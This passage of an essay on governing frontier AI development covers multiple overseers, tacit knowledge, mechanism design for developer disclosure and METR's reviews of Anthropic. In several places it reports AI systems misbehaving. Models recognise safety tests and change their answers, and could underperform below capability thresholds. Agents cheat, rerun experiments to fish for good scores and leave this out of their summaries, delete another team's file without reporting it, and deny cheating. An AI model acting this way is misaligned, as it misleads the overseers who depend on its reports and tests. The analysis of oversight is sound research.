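States and companies also choose among international bodies. Wealthy countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN trade body that favoured developing countries, first to another UN agency and then to the WTO. Leading AI companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seem to have given UN meetings less priority. Cihon and colleagues note that such forum shopping is not always harmful. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and obtained a ban in a new one.

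For AI, the effect of having several regulators depends on whether the danger stays within each regulator's borders. A company that wants to sell a model in fifty countries may need approval from all of them, and the strictest can then keep the model out of its own market. But the company can train the model wherever one government permits it, and if the model escapes or the company publishes its weights, the other forty-nine governments cannot undo that. For this kind of danger, one government's approval is enough, however strict the others are. Separate national regulators would need at least a common minimum standard and some way to enforce it on states that don't want one.

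Risks can also fall between overseers when each assumes that another is responsible. In 2020, Cihon and his co-authors found that international law did not clearly cover cyber warfare using AI or machines that could outperform people at every task. Publishing weights creates another gap, because once anyone can run a model, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The reviews of the Hugging Face break-in also left a gap, because METR had made clear that it was not conducting a comprehensive investigation into root causes, and no rule obliged any other outside body to conduct one. One authority with a broad mandate could at least assign the task, whereas a polycentric system needs someone to keep track of what no overseer is examining.

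### More projects, more chances

The most serious objection to variety concerns developers. Each project that builds highly capable AI might be the one that loses control of it, and a single failure could harm everyone. If each of five projects has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

On these invented figures, closing four of the five projects would remove nearly four-fifths of the danger. The authority would not need to know which project was the careless one, so the argument appeals to people who doubt how much an authority can know. The benefits of competition are not a direct rebuttal, because four excellent safety records do not make up for one catastrophe.

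But the calculation assumes that the surviving project still has a 2% risk. One project is safer only if losing its rivals and critics does not raise its risk above 9.6%. It would lose its rivals' scrutiny but also the pressure to race them. Forethought analysed the case for a single Western project and found it very unclear whether such a merger would do more good than harm.

The 9.6% could be wrong in either direction. If half of each project's 2% risk came from a flaw in a training method that all five used, the combined risk would be about 5.9%, because the five would often fail together. The single project's risk could then rise less before it lost its advantage over the five. But competition might make every project careless. If racing doubled each one's risk to 4%, the combined risk would be 18.5%, and the case for closing some of them would be much stronger. The risk also depends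 on how many dangerous models each project trains, since a single project that trained five in succession could take as many risks as five projects that trained one each.

A single project would also depend heavily on who ran it. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very capable leader of such a system does a great deal of good, partly by choosing other capable people, and a poor one presumably does corresponding harm. If a single project were equally likely to have good leaders who kept its risk to 1% or bad ones who let it reach 19%, its average risk would be 10%, slightly higher than the five projects' risk. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The argument shows that extra projects need a justification, but not that having only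 one is safest.

### Many overseers without many developers

The objection about extra projects does not apply to extra overseers, because they do not build anything that can escape. The number of overseers also need not match the number of developers. Even if there were only one developer, several bodies could each have to approve its models.

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of building a dangerous model, which causes a disaster if reviewers clear it. With one reviewer who clears 20% of dangerous models, each developer has a 2% risk of causing a disaster, the figure used above. The table gives the total risk for different numbers of developers and reviewers, again assuming that they fail independently.

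| | One reviewer | Two, both must agree | Two, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 2% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Five developers | 9.6% | 2.0% | 16.7% |

Five developers under two reviewers who can each block a release are about as safe as one developer under a single reviewer. If the reviewers partly share a blind spot, as described earlier, the 2.0% rises to about 5.4%, so several developers would need either more independent reviewers or better ones. Review before release also doesn't prevent harm during training or testing, as happened at Hugging Face, so overseers would have to be able to intervene at those stages too.

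The best use of several overseers is therefore to let each forbid dangerous acts, while leaving developers free to use any method that none has forbidden. An overseer watching several developers could also compare their accounts. But someone has to decide which bodies hold a veto, stop developers from avoiding those bodies, and make sure that each has its own access to the models. If the danger crosses borders, these tasks will require an international agreement backed by some central power. The central body could leave detailed judgements about models to others, but it would still need to know whether the overseers were independent and whether any of them was competent.

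## Can developers' knowledge be written down and passed on?

AI may weaken the knowledge problem. Hayek's planner could not know what a shopkeeper knew, but a head office whose software tracks every sale in real time can know much of it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) built an economic model of this change and concluded that powerful AI makes central control more efficient. If the same holds for AI development, an authority could obtain much of what only developers' engineers now know.

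### Who should own the ovens

The model is about firms. An example is a café chain with a head office and two shops, each run by a manager. A manager can put effort into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How much effort the manager makes depends on who owns the shop and its ovens, because ownership determines what the manager could earn if talks with head office broke down.

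Two numbers decide the outcome:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office directs both shops together (1 means no gain);
- α, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without head office, from 0 to 1.

Afterwards the three parties split the proceeds. Each gets the average of what they would add if the three joined one at a time, in every possible order. A manager joins before head office in half of the orders, and between head office and the other manager in a sixth of them. Let v be the value of a little more effort when the manager works with head office and only one shop. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is then

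managers own the shops: v/6 + αv/2

head office owns the shops: λv/6

Managers who own nothing can earn nothing alone, so they lose the αv/2 when head office takes over, but coordination multiplies what is left. Their reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Head office never has less reason to invest when it owns the shops, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If managers could realise half the value alone (α = 1/2), λ would have to exceed 2.5.

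All this assumes that a manager's knowledge can pass to head office along with the shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider the case where it cannot. A shop is then useless without the manager who understands it, so owning one manager's shop doesn't help head office in its dealings with the other. The λ drops out, the manager's reward under central ownership falls to v/6, and it is better for Hayek's "man on the spot" to own the shop, however large the coordination gain might have been.

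AI makes more knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts or eye movements, and find patterns that no person had noticed. Even in the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

A head office can also drown in what it receives. With N shops and the capacity to process only K of them, central ownership is better if

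λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten shops and α = 0.5, central control is justified only if the coordination gain, λ, exceeds 8.1 when head office can keep track of two shops, but only 1.6 when it can keep track of all ten. AI raises K, the number of shops head office can keep track of, so a much smaller coordination gain is enough.

Both inequalities are sufficient but not necessary conditions, so failing the test doesn't prove that control should stay local. Central ownership can still be better when λ is too low to pass, for instance if head office's own efforts matter far more than the managers'.

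The head office in this model owns the shops and shares in their profits. Of the three designs for an AI authority, only a joint project is much like that, since a licensing authority would not own the developers or share in their profits. The model also includes only what the parties earn and leaves out harm to other people, which is the main reason for wanting an authority. Nobody has estimated λ or α for AI companies.

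The reasoning about capacity applies better here. An authority would deal with few developers, but each produces far more records than a café does, and AI agents are quickly adding more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every eight hours of human labour. Unlike an engineer with a feel for error curves, an agent generally leaves a transcript of what it tried, which an authority with enough AI of its own could read.

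Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for exceptions, and frontier AI seems to fall under two of them. Machines learn rare cases badly, and the failures an authority most fears are rare. Local decisions may also work better during turbulence and innovation, when people must react quickly to what they see. The two economists expect such exceptions to cover less of the economy as AI improves. They also warn that centralised economic power can become centralised political power.

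### Knowledge that nobody has until somebody acts

In *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), which is partly a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the Cosmos Institute argues that they confuse different kinds of knowledge.

One of the institute's examples is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but could not list the cues she is responding to. The institute concedes that this alone proves little, since self-driving cars can drive, and Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Its deeper objection is that somebody has to decide what to record. A bank may keep the transcript and the accounts but no record of the handshake, and a system trained on those records learns only from what the bank chose to keep. The institute argues that such a system "won't recognize the moment when existing categories fail".

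The newest models already cast doubt on that prediction about machines. Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent had to determine how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. The agent received a simulator and could design four more experiments, but in some trials the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled this reliably at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. A faulty simulator is a much simpler problem than an evasive borrower. Still, some models can cope when the framework they were given doesn't fit, and that ability has improved within a single generation of models.

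The institute's other main argument doesn't depend on what AI can do. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman against the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so before the launch nobody had known that it would sell, and a planner could not have collected that knowledge from anyone. The institute adds Kirzner's point about alertness, that a planner could have all the facts and still miss the opportunity they presented.

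A far cleverer planner could have predicted demand for the Walkman better than Sony's surveys did, but someone would still have had to make it to find out whether the prediction was right. The same is true of many facts about frontier models, such as what millions of users will get them to do. Producing this knowledge requires a trial but not necessarily a market, and an authority can order or run trials. It would lack a dissenter who goes ahead when everyone else objects, though the Walkman is an awkward example of this because Morita prevailed by outranking his colleagues.

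### What bomb designers could not write down

How much of developers' know-how goes unwritten is an empirical question, and the classic comparison is nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of these weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making them. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like reinvention.

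The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the engineering problems involved in building the bomb. The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on those engineering problems.

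Some evidence, however, suggests that documents can teach a newcomer a great deal. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, choosing them because they knew little about the subject. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment". The physicists succeeded on paper, but they did not have to machine the parts or make the bomb work, the tasks that had required most of the people at Los Alamos.

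Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's description of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for an authority, because an inspector can interview engineers about things they have simply never written down, or software can record them at work.

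The idea of uninvention also applies to a halt. If nobody trained frontier models for twenty years, engineers' skills would fade, and a secret project would have to relearn them. Inspectors' ability to recognise such a project would fade too. But know-how about AI is harder to lose than know-how about bombs, because some of it ends up in code, in logs and in the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt, without anyone having to spell out each step.

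However, a vague prompt can hide a lot of expertise. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) makes this point about AI discoveries in general, including Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model. Experts may have contributed by training the model, choosing the problem and checking the answer. An authority that acquired only the model would have to choose the problems and check the answers itself.

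### Judgement for hire

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems and experiments "research taste". It used to be a standard example of something people learn only by working alongside others who have it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, choosing and interpreting experiments.

The study used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each run, the person or AI model under test described experiments in words, and the same separate AI agent always wrote the code and ran them, so that good programming would not be mistaken for good judgement. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing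 experiments, and the best attempt set the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it would typically match the expert's result with less than half the computing time, at an average cost of $282 a run against $9,123. With only eight tasks, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The trend is clearer, with the leading models' efficiency by this measure doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

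An authority short of experts could rent access to a model that has some of the judgement it would otherwise have to hire people for. But that judgement has passed from people into the model's weights without being written down, and neither the authority nor the developer can read it there. The authority would also be renting the model from one of the companies it oversees.

The tasks were easier than real research because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, since the experts could see their scores, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. But safety research rarely has a score at all. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human attempts began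 by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The crudest method, guessing that each score would equal the previous one, gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. So some of what people could once learn only by trying is becoming predictable, at least for routine experiments similar to those already run.

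It is less clear whether AI can also choose which problems to work on, and *TasteVal* did not test this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to write. Among the ideas and papers that didn't match each other, experts judged the AI's ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed, without knowing which were the AI's.

Experienced researchers disagree about which safety research is most promising, so their judgement can't simply be handed over as a single body of knowledge. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals and kept 92 comparisons, looking for cases where people agreed. Even so, it estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice only 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An authority that asked several developers the same question would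 get conflicting answers, even if they were all doing their best.

### When the recipe is not enough

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, tested two models on a harder task than choosing experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

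Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

*TasteVal* and the Epoch AI study are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 final model submissions they classified, or in any of the human experts' submissions. So models can now beat experts at combining and adjusting known methods over a few days, but Sol and Fable 5 still fell well short of people who had invented a method. That gap may already be smaller, since Opus 5.5 is newer than both models, and the evidence for it comes from only one invention, SDPO.

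The cases where models did know the method are better evidence about written knowledge. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the study was under way, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the best score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. The paper evidently left out something the method's human inventors could do, and the models did not supply it, even though they write excellent code.

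An authority that collected every developer's documents could likewise know what a developer had done without being able to repeat it, and it can't fully check findings it can't reproduce. AI research agents may eventually remove this difficulty. Import AI reported in August 2026 that Locus, a research agent from the start-up Intology, had beaten the human standard on a test of improving existing models, although it needed a huge amount of computation.

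The study also suggests that an authority would need to collect models' transcripts as well as their summaries. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Owen and Bye found out because they checked the work themselves, including the transcripts, where Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An authority that relied on the summaries would have been misled even if the company had passed them on in full.

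### What the developers do not know

Some of what an authority needs is not in the developers' records because they have not discovered it themselves. In May, OpenAI's engineers first noticed the traffic from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had disclosed everything it knew then, an authority would have been as puzzled as the engineers were.

Even measuring what a finished model can do is becoming difficult. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with unusually good access, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. Its estimate of how long a software task Sol could complete depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success credits the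 model with a skill it may not have used, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. More documents from OpenAI would not have settled which was right. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Disclosure to someone who cannot follow it

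Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that disclosure fails once an overseer can't understand what it receives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements and examines why the overseer in each cannot see what it needs to.

| Why the overseer cannot see | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the method secret | Software that advises American judges on sentencing | Yes |
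| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices in the United States | Partly |
| Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| There is nothing physical to count | Nuclear-style inspection applied to AI | No |
| The model behaves differently when tested | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| Companies set and mark their own tests | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

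An outside authority with the power to inspect companies would solve the problem of their marking their own tests. Cheaper AI helps with the volume of material. The lack of anything physical to count and the models' behaviour under test are harder problems to solve. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one, but an evaluation can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. An authority could hold the weights and full training logs of such a model and still not know how it would behave once released.

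Rost was the only rater of the six arrangements and offers the results as hypotheses. The comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of younger, weaker institutions. America's medical regulator did best, but it has had over a century of practice and can order recalls, while companies' commitments are recent and voluntary.

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) traces the difficulty to an assumption in theories of government that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. The paper's main example is an AI system that governs people, but its reasoning also applies to people who oversee AI. Courts, auditors and parliaments normally check an institution in separate ways. If none of them can follow what it does, those checks weaken together. Even formally independent overseers would then share a blind spot, so a second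 reviewer would not catch what the first missed.

An authority could use AI systems to explain other AI systems, but it would need grounds for trusting the explanations. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and the Epoch AI results give some hope for this reason. People who could not have invented SDPO could still have noticed the repeated runs in the transcripts. Checkers would lose this advantage if a model learned to leave such things out of its transcripts as well.

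Some forms of control require much less understanding. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without knowing how it works inside. The US Food and Drug Administration applies similar reasoning to medical devices that keep changing. The maker states in advance which changes it intends to make, and anything beyond them needs a new review. Rost suggests that frontier developers could agree on capability thresholds and tests beforehand, with an outside review whenever a model passed a threshold. The regulator would not have to understand every change, but it would depend on the tests to show when a model had crossed a threshold. A model that recognised the tests could perform below the threshold during testing.

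## Will developers tell the authority what they know?

A developer may want a model to look harmless. If it reports a dangerous ability, it may have to delay a release, and if it admits that a safeguard would be cheap, it may have to build one. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with this problem, starts from a desired result and works backwards to rules that would produce it. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, had been a research assistant to Oskar Lange, whose planned economy set rules for managers without giving them a reason to comply. In *The Design of Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* (1973), Hurwicz treated the rules as open to choice and asked which ones would lead people to reveal what they know while pursuing their own interests.

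### The price of the truth

An authority could try questionnaires, auctions, taxes or bargaining, and there are too many possible schemes to examine them all. The revelation principle, which several economists proved in the 1970s, makes it enough to examine schemes in which developers can do no better than tell the truth. Suppose that under some complicated scheme each developer gives whatever answers suit it best, given its true costs. The authority could instead ask for the true costs and promise to work out those same answers on the developer's behalf. No developer would gain by lying, because the authority would then work out answers suited to the wrong costs, and the outcome would be the same as before. So if no truth-telling scheme can achieve a result, no scheme can.

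In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson used the principle to calculate how much a regulator must pay a firm to report its costs truthfully. Suppose an authority wants a developer to run a programme of safety tests. The tests cost either $20 million or $60 million, and only the developer knows which. If the authority pays whatever cost the developer reports, a developer whose cost is $20 million will report $60 million and keep the difference. To be sure of getting the tests from either type of developer, the authority has to pay $60 million. The high-cost developer then breaks even, and the low-cost one keeps an information rent of $40 million.

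The authority could offer 2 instead. That leaves no rent, but a high-cost developer will refuse to do the tests. If the two costs are equally likely and the tests are worth V to society, offering 6 yields V − 6 and offering 2 yields (V − 2)/2 on average. Offering 6 is better only if V is more than 10.

If later tests are worth less than earlier ones, the best policy generally lies in between. The authority might offer 4 for the whole programme or 3 for half of it. The high-cost developer breaks even on half and would lose 2 on the whole. The low-cost developer gains 2 either way, so it has no reason to pretend its costs are high. Its rent has fallen from 4 to 2, but the high-cost developer now does only half the tests. The authority knowingly accepts too little safety work from some developers so that it overpays others by less.

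A real authority would probably order the tests and pay nothing. A developer could still gain from its private knowledge by claiming that the full programme would force it to give up frontier work or move abroad. If the authority couldn't tell whether this was true, it would have to either relax the rule or risk losing a developer it wanted to keep. A worldwide authority would be harder to threaten than a national regulator, since the developer would have nowhere to move.

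Baron and Myerson also assume that the regulator keeps its promises. A developer may hide its low costs this year if it expects that admitting them would bring heavier demands next year. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity for the same reason. The revelation principle also does not help with tacit knowledge, or with facts that nobody has discovered yet.

### Reports with nothing to back them

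An authority will often have only a developer's word to go on. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and their model might apply to AI as follows. A new AI system's risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The authority wants the strictness of its restrictions to match the risk, so it would answer a risk of 0.5 with a strictness of 0.5. The developer wants the strictness to be 0.1 lower, because harm to strangers affects it less than it affects society. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the one it wants.

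Exact reports can't work here. If the authority believed them, a developer whose risk was 0.5 would report 0.4. The authority would expect this and add 0.1 to the reported figure, so the developer would subtract 0.2, and soon the authority could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff, a. The authority responds to "below" with the middle of the lower range, a/2, and to "above" with the middle of the upper range, (a + 1)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly a must be indifferent between the two messages, so the response it wants must lie halfway between those two:

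a − 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 1)/2], which gives a = 0.7.

The authority therefore responds with 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose risk is 0.65 wants a response of 0.55. That is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so the developer truthfully says "below 0.7". A developer whose risk is 0.75 wants a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above 0.7".

More detailed reports require interests to be closer. N different messages can be credible only if

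2N(N − 1) × bias < 1,

where the bias is the gap between the responses the two sides want. With a bias of 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so two is the most the developer can credibly use. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two fail and the authority learns nothing. If the bias were only 0.01, seven messages would be possible.

The authority learns more from an admission of high risk than from a reassurance. "Above 0.7" narrows the risk to a range of 0.3, whereas "below 0.7" leaves a range of 0.7. Still, the two messages together remove 63% of the authority's expected squared error, so unbacked reports are worth having when developers' interests are fairly close to the authority's. Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would bring those interests closer and make the reports more informative. But the interests probably differ most over catastrophes, because no company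 could pay for the damage.

### Using developers to check one another

An authority that deals with several developers can learn about one from the others. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) describes a regulator that can see what each firm spent but not how little it could have spent, so it pays each firm the average cost of the others. If four comparable developers each spend 2 units on safety tests, the fifth receives 2 units whatever it spends. If it lets its own cost rise to 6, it loses 4, and it gains nothing by inflating its figures because its payment doesn't depend on them.

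Developers need not be alike for this to work. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a more general result in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), which needs only one party's private information to be a clue to another's. Suppose two developers' costs match four times out of five. The authority pays each one the cost it reports, but attaches a bet to any report of 6. The developer receives another 2 if its rival also reports 6, and pays back 8 if its rival reports 2. Assuming that the rival is honest, a developer expects to gain or lose from the bet:

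- with a true cost of 6: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0
- with a true cost of 2, falsely reporting 6: 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −6

The liar's expected loss of 6 exceeds the 4 it would gain from the higher payment. Each developer therefore does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to, and the rent disappears.

The scheme is fragile. An honest high-cost developer loses 8 one time in five and has to be able to afford that loss. If the developers' costs matched only 55% of the time, the penalty would have to rise to about 22 to eliminate a rent of 4. Worse, two low-cost developers that agreed to report 6 would each receive 8 for work that cost them 2. Collusion is a serious danger because there are only five to ten frontier companies, and all of them would like lighter rules. But each would also like the authority to hold back its rivals, so an agreement to lie might not last.

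A joint project would lose this comparison, because there would be no other developer with similar private information. It could set up competing teams, but they would share an employer and probably its blind spots. A licensing authority would keep the comparison and could make it without any bets, by giving every developer's models the same tests.

Gray Swan, a security company, published results of this kind in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which AI agents cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

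| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An authority could learn little from Neon's 8.0% alone about whether Google could have done better, but Astra's 0.8% makes it hard to argue that nobody can. The comparison is rougher than Shleifer's, since models differ in price and purpose as well as in the care their developers took, and the rates for Google's own three models vary widely. But Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

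None of these figures depends on a developer's honesty. Gray Swan runs the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. A model could still recognise a test and behave better than usual. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't help much. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

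### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Outside tests work best on finished models. An outsider needs a company's cooperation to learn about its unreleased models or the pace of its research. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026 with very different degrees of access.

An early METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Three more reviews followed in the autumn.

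| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | To review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto or redact it |
| November, on the speed of research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | To redact non-public information |

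In September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic chose to tell it but also ran a few tests of its own. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it.

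For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that scores on a general index of ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but this estimate depended partly on internal Anthropic models that the public had never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

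Access also showed how much a true statement can leave out. In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under 2 and suspected that even this was too high, but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Like "below 0.7" in Crawford and Sobel's model, "less than 2" may be true but leaves open whether the figure is 1.2 or 1.97. As Benzinga (2026) reported at the time, Anthropic did also acknowledge publicly that it had become less confident, because its best tests no longer registered further improvement.

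The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety commitments depend on such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

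Readers of the November assessment can't check most of its reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim, since speeding up AI research could make AI less safe. But withholding the information also helps Anthropic against its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

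METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why this matters. If a developer can withhold evidence but not fake it, an authority can assume the worst about anything missing. Developers with the best results will then publish them, which makes the rest look worse, so those with the next-best results publish too, and so on. But this works only if the authority knows that the evidence exists and that the developer has no innocent reason to withhold it. METR's disclosure meets only the first condition. An authority that could read the evidence in confidence would have less need to guess, but it would then hold valuable secrets from every developer, making it a target for theft.

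Outside review can also uncover things the developer doesn't know. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its earlier search for break-ins by its own models had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and even an honest report during that time would have left it out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, notes that the company revised an earlier risk rating as a result.

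All this comes from a company that gave the evaluators access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a common exercise in which METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But participation was voluntary, and a company with something serious to hide would have had the most reason to refuse.

### Needing information to demand information

Legal powers would stop developers from refusing to share what they know, but regulators may need information before they can use those powers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four American and European laws and bills treat models that a company uses only internally, for instance to write code or design the next model. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, and researchers and rivals examine it. None of this happens with an internal model, which may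 also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

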